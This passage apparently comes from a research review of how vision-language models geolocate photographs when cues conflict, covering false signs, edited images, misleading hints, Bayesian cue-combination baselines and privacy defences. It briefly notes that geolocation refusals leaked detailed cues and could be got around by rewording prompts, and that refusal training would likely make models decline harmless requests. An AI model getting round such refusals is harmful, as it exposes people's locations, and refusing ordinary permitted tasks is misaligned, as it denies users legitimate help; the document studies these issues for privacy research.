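| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Defensive | 49.0% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Separate evidence | 32.8% | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Defensive | 19.3% | 18.7 |

With the defensive prompt, Gemini reported conflicts more than three times as often, and its average score fell slightly. GPT-4o mini reported fewer conflicts, and its average score rose. On Google street views, Gemini's score rose from 46 to 51 as it reported more conflicts, but on Baidu street views it fell from 28 to 20.

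The defensive prompt worked on the removals truck in Virginia. The street had American suburban houses, and the traffic kept to the right. When Gemini described the evidence separately, it reported no conflict, relied on the text and answered Sydney, 15,700 km away. With the defensive prompt, it reported the conflict, relied on the scene and came within 6 km of the true location.

Detecting a conflict helps only if the model then relies on the correct cues and the scene contains enough evidence to locate it without the sign. Gemini scored much lower on the text-removed scenes from Baidu (22) than on those from Google (50), which may be why discounting the text did not help on the Baidu scenes. Both models are fairly old and cheap, so newer ones may well behave differently.

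### What the benchmark leaves unmeasured

The four altered versions are synthetic. People checked 120 images with replacement text and found the text fully readable in 105 and partly readable in the rest, with little damage to the surroundings. They did not rate the text-removed images, which are the baseline for measuring both the change in error and movement toward the target. The editor also changed at most three pieces of text per image, so a telephone number or a second street sign might still point to the true location.

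The measures that involve a false target cover far fewer scenes than the other measures. Only 1,732 of the false names had usable coordinates. The published target rates seem to be based on even fewer. For Google street views, 701 photographs had a target, but all 20 published percentages correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 181. If the sample was 181, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 1.1% represents two photographs.

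The benchmark's most serious gap for testing which rule models use is that it does not measure how strongly each scene supports the true location. In the text-removed version, the model gives one answer without a probability. The target rate counts following a false sign on a bare brick wall, which is sensible, the same as following one in front of a whole street of contrary evidence, which probably isn't.

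*GeoContext* comes closer to measuring this, though it uses a hint in the prompt instead of a sign in the picture. Five models, including Claude Opus 5, located street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities, once without a hint and once after the sentence "I took this photo near X", where X was 0.5 to 6 km away. The hint is true but imprecise, so a model that just repeats it is wrong by a known distance.

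The researchers divided the sites by how often models came within 1 km without any hint. At the 65 sites where this happened less than half the time, and with hints up to 3 km away, the median answer was exactly as far from the camera as the hint was. At the other 44 sites, the median error was 69% of the hint's distance for the nearest hints and 24% for the farthest. So the models relied on the hint more where the picture offered less, which a Bayesian observer would do. (A single-cue rule would too, if it compared the hint with the strongest cue in the picture.)

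Two of the results look less rational. Models repeated an obscure reference point about as often as a famous one (23% versus 24%), although people rarely use obscure ones to say where they are. At the 44 easier sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash was about 8 percentage points less accurate with a nearby hint than with none. True information should not make an ideal observer less accurate on average, so this model gave the hint too much weight.

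A warning that the user might be wrong raised accuracy by 4 points at the easier sites but made no clear difference at the harder ones. Like the defensive prompt, the warning helped when the model had better evidence to rely on.

### False coordinates and misleading landmarks

GPS coordinates in an image file would normally be a decisive cue. In 2025, Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, gave o3 images with false coordinates in their metadata. o3 still found the real locations, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, a blog post about the test, Willison quotes a reply in which o3 described coordinates in suburban Bangkok as "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo". It suggested that someone had faked the data, or that a device had saved an old position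 with a screenshot.

o3 used the scene to judge whether the coordinates were genuine, whereas a model that always preferred the most precise cue would have answered Bangkok. It is unclear how many cues o3 needed, because one unmistakable hillside of coffee plants could rule out a Bangkok suburb. The test was also informal, with no count of how often the trick failed. Patterson had to remind o3 to read the metadata, and the cues conflict only if the model reads the false coordinates. o3 also searched the web in some rounds, and in one of them it seems to have found the name of the town on a website.

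Landmarks can mislead as well. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, studied real photographs such as one of a tower in Hangzhou, China, that looks like the Eiffel Tower. They obtained the probabilities that a model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gave to different places when it saw the whole photograph, the photograph with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. If F is the place that the landmark alone suggests and T is the true place, their two measures amount to:

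pull = log P(F | whole) − log P(F | masked)

harm = pull − [ log P(T | whole) − log P(T | masked) ]

The harm is how far the landmark shifts the log-odds from the true place toward the false one. This is the same quantity as the evidence in bits in the earlier examples, except for the base of the logarithm.

Zhou and colleagues kept 3,000 photographs in which both measures were positive. The median pull was 2.37 and the median harm 0.28. If these are natural logarithms, a typical landmark made the false place about 11 times as probable but raised the odds of the false place over the true one by a factor of only 1.3 (0.4 bits). The landmark must usually have made the true place much more probable too. Perhaps the two places were often in the same country, or the masked photograph contained so little that the model spread its guesses widely.

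The researchers selected photographs in which the landmark misled a model, so the collection does not show how often landmarks mislead models. GPT-4o, which they did not use in the selection, placed 68% of the photographs within 750 km of their true locations and 31% within 25 km.

A more revealing photograph, left out of the collection, was taken in Ukraine. The model answered Russia when shown only the landmark, and again when shown the photograph with the landmark masked. When shown the whole photograph, it gave Russia a lower probability than it had with the landmark masked, and the balance between the two countries shifted towards Ukraine. Under the single-cue rule, combining two parts that each suggest Russia should still produce Russia, with at least as much confidence. The model seems to have used the landmark and its surroundings together, though this is a single case and the mask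 itself may have affected the answer.

### When all the false clues agree

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, the scenery around a false sign may contradict it. Shi and colleagues made the false evidence coherent, to protect people's privacy. For each of their 525 photographs, a model chose a false location with a similar climate, terrain and vegetation, then planned about three small edits to match it. Most of the edits changed text. In a photograph of a ship, the edits changed the name "Berkeley" to "Sydney", replaced the American flag with an Australian one, and added a faint watermark with a Sydney caption.

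The models in this test could search the web, and they listed the clues before reasoning from country to street. They were still easy to mislead. The share of photographs that GPT-5-mini placed within 25 km fell from 48% to 9%, and for Gemini-3-Flash it fell from 58% to 12%. (Removing clues without adding false ones only brought GPT-5-mini down to 44%.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that small clues act as "decisive anchors" for precise answers. But an observer who added up all the evidence would probably have made many of the same mistakes, because the false sign's location matched the climate, plants and terrain in the scene. To test whether a model combines many cues or relies on one, a researcher would need to choose a false location that a known number of weak cues contradict.

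Shi and colleagues read the model's reasoning for the edited photographs that it still located precisely. In 65% of them, the model had explicitly rejected the false clues because they did not fit the rest of the scene. In the other 35%, a distinctive combination of visual patterns still identified the place, much as a landmark would. Both results suggest that the model compares cues with one another, at least when it writes out its reasoning. But the researchers chose only cases the model got right, so the results don't show how often it identified a conflict and still gave the wrong location.

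Shi and colleagues also told the models to look for and discard conflicting clues. This lowered Gemini-3-Flash's median error on the edited photographs from 1,156 km to 749 km, still far above its 9 km on the originals. Even when a model correctly discards a false sign, it still can't see the original sign.

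## Erasing a cue compared with adding a false one

Removing a sign from a street photograph often leaves a model's answer unchanged, while adding a false sign can move the answer to another continent. These results come mostly from different studies of different photographs, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Xu and colleagues made both kinds of edit to the same photographs to test GeoCloak, their privacy tool.

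### How GeoCloak edits a photograph

GeoCloak edits one region of a photograph, and o3 makes most of the decisions:

1. o3 lists the cues to the location, marks where each one is and rates its relevance.
2. GeoCloak ranks the cues with the score described earlier, which mostly favours small ones.
3. For the top-ranked cue, o3 writes three editing instructions. Removal erases the cue and fills in the background. Replacement swaps it for something less informative or misleading. Addition introduces a new cue that suggests another place.
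4. Segmentation software outlines the region, and an image generator carries out each instruction inside the outline.
5. o3 locates the original and the three edited versions. GeoCloak keeps the version whose guess is furthest from the guess for the original.

The last step doesn't use the true location, so an edit can win by moving one wrong guess to another.

To compare the operations, Xu and colleagues skipped the last step and applied the same kind of edit to every photograph. They also tried covering the region with a white patch and blurring it. The table shows how often o3 gave the right answer on their 172 photographs.

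| Edit to the top-ranked cue | Country | State | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 72.4% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| White patch | 95.5% | 67.0% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Blur | 93.2% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 10.1% |
| Removal | 95.6% | 68.5% | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Replacement | 75.9% | 46.6% | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| Addition | 71.4% | 42.7% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Whichever of the last three moved the guess furthest | 72.2% | 39.6% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

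Erasing a cue reduced the number of cities o3 identified correctly by about a quarter, and adding a false cue reduced it by more than half. The gap is wider for countries, where erasing a cue lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points (roughly four photographs) and adding a false one lowered it by about 26 (roughly 45).

The differences between patching, blurring and removing are too small to mean much. The figure for the unedited photographs, 28.64%, also doesn't match any whole number out of 172, so the percentages may not all be calculated from the same photographs.

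The country scores have a bigger problem because the photographs come from a benchmark by Luo and colleagues that, according to Shi and colleagues, covers only California. A model that answered "United States" every time would get nearly every country right, so o3's high score after a cue was removed is weak evidence that other cues took over. The drop after a false cue was added is more impressive, because the false cue had to overcome both that default and the rest of the scene.

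### Why a false cue does more than a missing one

Xu and colleagues think that a few distinctive cues, such as shop names, anchor the answer, and that broader context refines it. If an anchor disappears, the model gives the remaining cues more weight and often still names the same place. A false cue gives it a new anchor. In the photograph from Columbus, Ohio, removing the Tiffany storefront left the answer unchanged, but adding a plaque with the name of a plaza changed it to Coral Gables, Florida.

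An observer who simply added up the evidence could do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the storefronts favour Columbus over Coral Gables by 5 bits, and three other independent cues favour it by 3, 2 and 1 bits. The plaque favours Coral Gables by 8 bits. With equal prior odds, the probability of Columbus would be:

| Photograph | Observer who adds all the evidence | Observer who follows the strongest cue |
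|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.95% | 97% |
| Storefronts removed | 98.5% | 89% |
| Plaque added | 89% | 0.4% |
| Plaque in place of the storefronts | 20% | 0.4% |

Removing the storefronts changes neither observer's answer, because the other cues also point to Columbus. An editor can erase only the evidence already in the photograph, but can make a false cue as strong as they like. If the plaque provided 12 bits of evidence, both observers would answer Coral Gables.

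Both rules therefore predict that adding a false cue will usually have more effect than erasing a cue, and GeoCloak's results don't favour either rule. As in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, the strength of the cues is unknown, so nobody can identify the photographs on which the rules disagree.

The replacement results are harder to explain because o3 did better after replacement than after addition, both for cities (15.4% against 13.2%) and for streets (9.3% against 4.9%). In the example, replacing the storefronts with the plaque misleads both observers at least as much as adding it beside them. The false cues probably differed between the two kinds of edit. The instructions allow a replacement that is merely less informative, whereas an addition has to introduce something new. The image generator also made every edit inside the outline of the original cue, so some "added" cues may have covered part of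 it.

A cleaner test would paint the same false sign on two copies of a photograph, beside the true sign in one and over the true sign in the other. If a model adds up the evidence, the false sign should mislead it more often when the true sign is covered. If it follows the strongest cue, covering the true sign should change its answer only when that sign is a stronger cue than the false one.

One of Shi and colleagues' tests suggests that a false cue can change a model's first guess without removing the true location from its candidates. On photographs they had edited to support a false location, GPT-5-mini's success rate within 25 km rose from 9% to 27% when it could name three candidates instead of one, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 12% to 24%. An observer who added up evidence would also keep the true place as a runner-up. But extra guesses raise the success rate anyway, and Shi and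 colleagues don't report the same comparison for the unedited photographs.

### Whether another cue takes over

With the top-ranked cue removed, o3 still got 77% as many cities right as before. It may have relied on other cues instead, as Xu and colleagues believe, or the top-ranked cue may have contributed little. The second explanation is plausible because the ranking can put a small but uninformative object first. Removing cues in pairs as well as singly would help distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues edited only one cue at a time.

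The ranking test, described earlier for cities, seems to show that the top-ranked cues do matter. The differences were just as clear for countries, where o3 scored 96.5% after an edit to the lowest-ranked cue, 87.3% after one to a random cue and 72.2% after one to the top-ranked cue. For states, the scores were 65.7%, 57.4% and 39.6%, in the same order.

But GeoCloak was free to add a false cue in all three conditions, and editing the lowest-ranked cue had almost no effect on the predicted country. Perhaps that cue was usually something large, such as a façade or a row of trees, and replacing it only produced another façade or row of trees. A small top-ranked cue is more likely to be a sign, which can carry the name of a distant city. The top-ranked cues may therefore be good places to write a false name rather than the cues o3 had relied on. Repeating the test with removal alone would help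 settle this.

Shi and colleagues give somewhat better evidence about what removal does at different scales, since their 525 photographs come from around the world. Removing the revealing clues cost GPT-5-mini 36% of its correct answers at 1 km, 9% at 25 km and 4% at 750 km. This fits the mixed position, in which a few specific cues fix the street and many others support the country. Coherent false clues did far more at every scale, lowering the share within 750 km from 79% to 36%. (Adding only a faint watermark with the false location did little, and left 72% within that radius.)

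### Testing other models

Because o3 chose the cue, wrote the edits and picked the winning edit, GeoCloak might have worked only on o3. Xu and colleagues checked this by testing the finished images on seven other models not involved in the editing. GPT-5's city accuracy fell from 32% to 9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 45% to 12%, and Claude Opus 4's from 21% to 5%.

After the edits, o3 kept 33% of its original city accuracy, more than the other models, which kept between 9% and 29%. The full procedure's effect therefore doesn't depend on testing o3 against itself. The difference between removing and adding cues might, because Xu and colleagues compared the two only on o3, using false cues that o3 itself had predicted would mislead.

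Accuracy can also drop without a change in the evidence. Random noise across the whole image lowered Claude Opus 4's country accuracy from 89% to 57%, although people could still see every cue.

The method also worked outside California. On 600 street views from 60 cities, o3's country accuracy fell from 74% to 34% and its city accuracy from 58% to 24%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 87% to 44% and from 67% to 26%. This set would have been better than the California one for comparing how removal and addition affect the country guess, but Xu and colleagues did not report the two separately on it.

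### Editing until the country is hidden

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a different tool, also called *GeoCloak*, that edits a photograph over up to 20 turns. In each turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro examines the photograph and an editing agent changes one or more clues. The process stops early if Gemini no longer names the right country. The agent can erase or replace things, add a decoy, restyle part of the background or apply pixel-level noise.

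Hiding the city took a median of 2 turns, and hiding the country took 5. Erasing an object accounted for 37% of the edits that first hid a city but only 17% of those that first hid a country. Replacing text was the most common way to hide a country, at 37%. Wu and colleagues conclude that identifying a city often depends on one specific clue that an editor can remove, while clues to the country are spread through the scene.

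The way the researchers counted successes may exaggerate this pattern. The agent usually replaces text with words from another country, so a successful replacement is likely to hide both the city and the country, and they count it only at the country level. The agent also starts with small clues, so by the fifth turn it may have run out of things to erase.

Still, persistent editing can evidently overcome redundant cues. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one guiding the edits, identified the correct country for 86% of photographs before editing and 25% after, and the correct city for 51% before and 14% after. These results exclude photographs dominated by a world-famous landmark.

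Wu and colleagues also asked whether photographs with more clues are easier to locate. On average, 6.8 of their 11 combinations of model and method found the right city when Gemini had listed five clues, but only 5.1 did when it had listed seven. They infer that the specificity of the clues matters more than their number. This would also be true for an observer who adds up the information from every clue, since seven vague clues can provide less information than one street name. However, the averages for seven clues are consistent with a group of only 17 photographs, and Gemini may have listed one cue as several.

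### Defences when cues are redundant

People can edit a photograph before posting it. Developers can train a model to refuse to locate photographs, or try to remove its knowledge of particular cues. The table lists what each defence would need. Its entries are inferences from the experiments, since no study here compares the three defences directly.

| Defence | If one cue is decisive | If cues are redundant |
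|---|---|---|
| Edit the photograph | Erase that cue | Erase many cues, or add false evidence that outweighs the rest |
| Train the model to refuse | Withhold the location and that cue | Withhold the location and nearly all the cues |
| Remove the model's knowledge | Remove what links that cue to a place | Remove the links for many kinds of cue |

Wu and colleagues' agent needed a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 to edit a photograph. Twenty volunteers judged 85% of Xu and colleagues' edited images natural, compared with 98% of the originals. But unlike a blurred sign, a convincing false sign also misinforms friends who see the picture.

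Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, avoid visible false signs. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, to reconstruct the photograph with slight changes throughout. At each step, a second model, GeoCLIP, measures how well the emerging image matches the coordinates of a false location. The method then adjusts the image to reduce a combined penalty:

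penalty = (1 − match with the false location) + a · roughness + b · change in edges

The weights a and b control how strongly the method preserves the picture's appearance. Nobody has to list the cues, because the method spreads the false evidence across the image. The table shows the share of all photographs that models placed within each radius, before and after the false evidence was added.

| Photographs | Model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
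|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, California | GPT-5 | 19% → 2% | 59% → 33% | 89% → 74% | 91% → 95% |
| Everyday, California | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% → 3% | 61% → 46% | 99% → 86% | 100% → 95% |
| Street views, 88 countries | GPT-5 | 5% → 2% | 20% → 14% | 45% → 34% | 80% → 63% |

The method is good at hiding which street a photograph was taken on but poor at hiding which country. Even at the city scale, Gemini's median error on the everyday photographs grew only from 18 km to 26 km. GPT-5's score at 750 km rose because it answered more often, and unanswered photographs count as misses.

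Wang, Li and colleagues repainted the houses, trees and plants in photographs to hide the country. On a small set of the Californian photographs, models still named the right country in 50% to 85% of their answers. On the street views, GPT-5's country accuracy fell from 85% to 49%. These edits erased true cues and added false ones at the same time, so they don't show how much erasing alone would lower accuracy.

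The researchers also measured how the slight changes affected other tasks. GPT-5's captions for protected images scored 9.83 out of 10 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 10 for the originals. An image classifier's accuracy stayed at 50%, and an unsafe-content detector went from 85.7% to 84.3%. The losses look negligible, but the samples may have been tiny, since the classifier's scores are consistent with as few as six images. The tests also didn't cover the repainted houses and plants.

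Cues can also be redundant across photographs. Someone who posts three pictures of the same street gives a stranger three chances to find a cue. Shi and colleagues point out that if each picture suggested a different false place, the mismatch would reveal the edits. They propose using one false location for the whole set but haven't tested this.

Training a model to refuse changes its answer, so it can block a location however many cues led to it. But the model has to recognise the request. Wu and colleagues found that o3 refused 28% of the time when a two-stage prompt asked it to analyse the location clues first, and never when they asked only where a photograph was taken.

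Wang, Li and colleagues found that when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to give a photograph's location, more than 94% of the refusals still described the relevant cues in detail. If one cue were decisive, leaving it out might be enough to hide the location, but if the cues are redundant, a reader could work from whichever ones the model mentioned or give them to another model. The researchers also found that changing the prompt could get around the refusals.

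A model can give a less precise location instead of refusing. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) tests a way to match the precision of the answer to the context without changing the model's parameters. The method did better than a light form of fine-tuning on two small models and worse on two others. The gains came from a better balance between revealing too much and too little, not simply from revealing less. But these results measure what a model discloses, and it can probably still work out the location.

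None of these studies measures whether training a model to refuse makes it worse at ordinary tasks. Such a model would probably also decline harmless requests, such as helping someone label old holiday photographs.

None of the studies removes what a model has learned about particular cues, so the effects and drawbacks of doing so can only be inferred. It would be much like erasing those cues from the photograph. GeoCloak's removal results therefore suggest that a model would lose about a quarter of its correct cities if it could no longer interpret one cue in each photograph. Removing what it has learned about a whole class of cues would have a larger effect. When Li, Yu and colleagues masked all the text in street scenes, o3 lost about half of its correct cities. Neither kind of removal would give the model false evidence pointing to another place.

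Web search could also restore some of what a developer had removed from a model. In Shi and colleagues' tests with a simple prompt, GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% of photographs within 1 km of their true location without search and 11.1% with it, although search slightly lowered the share placed within 25 km. A model that no longer had the knowledge of which town a street is in could search for the street's name, as long as it could still read the sign.

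The knowledge is also hard to separate from other abilities. In one of Wu and colleagues' photographs, the top-ranked clue is a small floor sign in Khmer script, which identifies the country as Cambodia. A model that could no longer connect the script with Cambodia might also struggle to tell a traveller what language the sign is in.

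## Fitting a Bayesian baseline to a model's answers

To judge whether a model's answer should have changed in response to a false sign, a researcher needs to know how strongly the sign and the rest of the scene each influence that model. To build a Bayesian baseline, the researcher measures how far each piece of evidence moves the model's answer when it appears alone, then calculates how an observer who adds up the evidence would answer when the pieces appear together. The researcher then compares that result with the model's actual answer. Barua and colleagues did this for passages of text paired with images. No published study appears to have done it for cues to a photograph's location, but most of the method would still apply.

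### Four measurements for each question

Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that support different answers. For "What color is the sky?", the image shows a clear blue sky, while the passage describes an overcast, gray one. The images came from three existing collections, one each of scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes.

They then blurred the image at six levels, from no blur to 32 pixels, and replaced some of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels, from none to all. Combining each blur level with each replacement level gives 36 versions of every question.

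For each version, they compared how probable the model found the two answers. The score is the log-probability of the passage's answer minus that of the image's answer, so a positive score favours the passage. They measured it in four conditions:

- s₀: the question alone
- s_T: the question with the passage
- s_V: the question with the image
- s_both: the question with both

The four main models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, were small and open-weight. All of them shifted towards the passage as the image got blurrier and towards the image as the passage got noisier. How quickly they shifted depended on the material. On scanned documents, a blur of 2 pixels was enough to move Qwen3.5 from the image's answer to the passage's, probably because even slight blur makes small print illegible.

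### Deriving the prediction

With e_T and e_V for the evidence from the passage and the image, the Bayesian sum is:

s_both = s₀ + e_T + e_V

As before, the sum treats the sources as independent. Nobody can observe e_T and e_V directly, but the passage alone gives s_T = s₀ + e_T, so e_T = s_T − s₀. Likewise, e_V = s_V − s₀. Substituting both gives the calibrated prediction:

s_both = s_T + s_V − s₀

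The last term subtracts the model's initial preference, which s_T and s_V both include, so that the sum counts it only once. Suppose a model favours "gray" by 1 bit before seeing any evidence and by 4 bits with the passage, but favours "blue" by 2 bits with the image. The prediction is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit for "gray", or a probability of 67%. Without the subtraction, it would be 2 bits, or 80%.

The calibrated prediction has nothing to fit. The second version gives each source a weight:

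s_both = s₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

The researchers fitted one pair of weights for each model on each collection. In this formula, blurring an image changes e_V but not the image's weight. They measured e_V again for every version of the image.

They compared these predictions with those of two alternative models. The first uses only whichever of s_T and s_V is further from zero. The second adds an interaction term, β_I e_T e_V, to the weighted sum, so that the influence of the passage can depend on how strongly the image favours an answer.

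### How well the predictions fit

To make the test harder, Barua and colleagues fitted the weights only on the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged. They then predicted the scores for the other 25, in which both were damaged, using questions they had not used in the fitting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the real scores that each prediction accounts for.

| Model | More confident source | Calibrated sum | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with interaction |
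|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Adding the interaction term raised R² by at most 0.001. In three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the weighted sum scored 0.76 to 0.87, while the more confident source scored 0.27 to 0.59.

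The researchers also tested the weights on different kinds of damage, blacking out pixels instead of blurring them and making the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them. For the four main models, the old weights predicted the new scores almost as well as freshly fitted ones did, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

The comparison with the single-source rule is less one-sided than the table suggests, because the weighted sum has two fitted numbers and the single-source rule has none. The calibrated sum, which also has none, beat the single-source rule by only 0.02 to 0.11. On the real-world scenes, the collection most like street photographs, it had a slightly lower R² than the single-source rule for three of the four models. (It did better on a second measure, which compares probabilities instead of log-odds.)

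A fairer alternative to the weighted sum would multiply each source by a fitted weight and then use only the larger product. Barua and colleagues didn't test that rule, but they tried a random forest, a flexible method that can learn to switch between sources. Trained on all 36 versions, it improved on the weighted sum by at most 0.015. A weighted switching rule is therefore unlikely to predict much better than the weighted sum, though it might predict almost as well.

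The scores also reflect a quick judgement between two supplied answers. When the models reasoned before choosing, their choice matched the sign of the score in 75% to 82% of cases, and in 82% to 94% of the cases with the strongest preferences.

### Following text while weighting images more

Earlier studies described some models as having "blind faith in text" and others as preferring images. A model might favor text because the passage contains stronger evidence, or because the model gives more weight to text than to equally strong evidence from an image. The weighted sum separates these two possible causes.

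Qwen3.5 gives text only 56% to 68% of the weight it gives images, yet on undamaged real-world scenes it tends to follow the passage. After converting the published averages to bits, the sum works out like this:

| Source | Evidence | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 6.9 bits | 0.48 | 3.3 bits towards the passage's answer |
| Image | 2.4 bits | 0.71 | 1.7 bits towards the image's answer |
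| Question alone | | 1 | 0.1 bits towards the image's answer |

The passage outweighs the image by a little under 1.5 bits, which gives a 73% probability that the model follows the text. If the model treated the two sources equally, with both weights at 1, that probability would be 95%. The model follows the text because the passage states its answer outright, while the image needs interpreting.

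If a clear place name is far stronger evidence than anything else in the picture, a model could follow most false street signs without giving signs too much weight.

Most of the fitted weights were well below 1, as if the models discounted both the image and the text when the two disagreed. This is probably partly an artefact, because random error in the single-source scores pulls fitted weights towards zero. When the researchers fitted averages over many questions instead, the image weights rose to roughly 1. But the text weights for Qwen3.5 and GLM stayed between 0.55 and 0.74, so those two models seem to discount text.

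### Combining estimates of a number

Ma and colleagues tested larger and better-known models with a benchmark called BayesBench, in which the answers are numbers. Its nine models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick. In three of its four tasks, a model can receive the same quantity as text, as an image or as both: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. (The researchers call the first task "location", but it has nothing to do with geography.)

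The researchers predicted each model's combined answers from its text-only and image-only answers, using equal, fitted and inverse-variance weights. The simpler of their two inverse-variance rules depends only on how much the answers vary, so a model that kept repeating one wrong number would seem perfectly reliable. The other uses the true values to correct each source's systematic errors and allows for errors that tend to occur together. Cues in a photograph overlap, so a baseline for geolocation would need something like the second rule.

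GPT-5 Mini was very accurate but combined the sources poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from the image, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If the errors are independent and mostly random, the ideal weight on the image is

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²) = 0.0025

or a quarter of one percent. Even a 10% weight would more than double the error, to about 0.022. GPT-5 Mini's combined answers still moved with the image more than they should have. This is the opposite mistake to the single-cue rule, because the model went on using a poor cue when it had one that was nearly perfect.

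Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers were more accurate than the inverse-variance rule predicted, and a random forest reproduced them better than any weighted average did. Perhaps one source helped the model interpret the other. Similarly, recognising the language of one sign in a photograph might help a model read a half-hidden word on another. Adding up the information each sign gives alone would then underestimate what the model could learn from both.

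### The ruler experiments

In BayesBench, the text and the image always describe the same quantity. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested text and images that conflicted. They showed six open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. A sentence also stated a position, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". They used six levels of blur and noise for the image and six levels of precision for the sentence.

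Each model first answered 200 trials at every level with one source alone, which gave its error for that source. It then answered 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations, with the two sources up to 0.10 apart. For each combination, the researchers used regression to estimate the weight on the image, which is how far the answer moved when the position in the image moved. They compared this weight with the ideal weight implied by the model's own errors.

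All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but the increase was too small. When the ideal weight rose by 0.1, the actual weight rose by only 0.01 to 0.08. Averaged over the combinations, the weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 depending on the model, against an ideal of 0.15 to 0.54. Qwen3-VL-32B also put too much weight on the image, 0.70, when the image was clean and the sentence was exact.

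Much of what looked like weighting in this experiment was probably switching between the image and the sentence. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of individual answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. Average answers can't distinguish switching from blending. Suppose the image shows 0.60, the sentence implies 0.50 and the average answer is 0.53, so the weight on the image is 0.3. The model may have blended the sources and answered 0.53 every time, or it may have copied the sentence on 70% of trials and read the image on the other 30%.

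A second experiment shows how a baseline can go wrong. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked the models what colour they were. They tried to predict the answers by combining what each model expected of bananas with what it saw when the question didn't name the object. They checked this method on things like cars and umbrellas, which have no usual colour, so expectations shouldn't matter. The predicted probabilities were still off by up to 0.32, and the researchers dropped the baseline. Without the check, they could have taken the baseline's errors as evidence that the models were irrational.

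### How far this carries to photographs

These experiments combine two sources that reach the model separately, whereas a photograph's cues all arrive in one image. A model could add the evidence from a passage to the evidence from an image, as Barua and colleagues found, and still rely on only one feature of the image. Their result makes it more plausible that models add up cues within a photograph, but doesn't show that they do.

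The missing interaction is also less informative for photographs. The passages and images came from separate processes, so we had little reason to expect one to make the other redundant. Cues in a photograph overlap, so an interaction between them could be a sign of good reasoning.

Training may also matter. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained a robot-control model on images that each contained a coloured square identifying the task. The model barely learned to use the square, apparently because the written instruction already specified the task. A geolocation model might similarly have learned little from weak cues that usually appeared beside a stronger one.

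Three studies come close to a geolocation version, without fitting a baseline.

**Hints in the prompt.** *GeoContext* measured how fast the error grew as the user's hint moved further from the camera. On its scale, a model that ignored the hint would have a slope of 0, and one that always repeated it would have 0.176. The five models together had a slope of 0.082, 47% of the way from ignoring the hint to always repeating it. Claude Opus 5 was at 28% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 59%. Making three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence before answering had no clear effect on how often they repeated the hint. *GeoContext* didn't measure how certain each model was from the photograph alone, so it couldn't calculate what the slope should have been. As with the ruler, the 47% could also include a good deal of switching.

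Zhou and colleagues showed their model three views, which supply three of the four measurements in the Bayesian prediction, all but the model's preference with no picture. They conclude that a landmark's influence "is not always additive", partly because each part of the Ukrainian photograph suggested Russia.

Simple addition could explain that photograph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model favours Russia over Ukraine by 3 bits before it sees any of the photograph. It favours Russia by 2 bits when shown only the landmark, and by 1 bit when shown only the surroundings. The model answers Russia both times, but the landmark has supplied 1 bit of evidence for Ukraine and the surroundings 2 bits. The prediction for the whole photograph is therefore 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, an even chance of either country. Testing whether the cues add up requires measuring the model's initial preference.

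*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) multiplies the probability a model assigns to each label for a photo by the probability of that label at the photo's location, which is the same as adding log-odds. But the researchers do this multiplication themselves, so the result doesn't show how a model would combine the two sources of information.

### A version for geolocation

A researcher could adapt the method by treating each cue in a photograph as a separate source:

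1. Choose pairs of places that the model finds about equally likely, such as Leeds and Dublin. People drive on the left in both, and most shop signs are in English.
2. For each pair, prepare street scenes that could plausibly be in either place, with meaningless lettering on the signs. The text-removed images from *SIGNPOST-Bench* would be a possible starting point. The model's log-odds for such a scene take the place of s₀.
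3. Add one cue at a time, for example a shop sign, a style of house front, a kind of road marking and some street furniture. The change in log-odds is that cue's evidence. Blur the sign to four different degrees and measure each one.
4. Cross the cues. With the sign missing or at one of four strengths, and each of the other three cues present or absent, there are 40 versions of each scene.
5. Fit the weights on the 23 versions with no more than two cues. Then predict the 17 versions with three or four cues, in scenes that played no part in the fitting.
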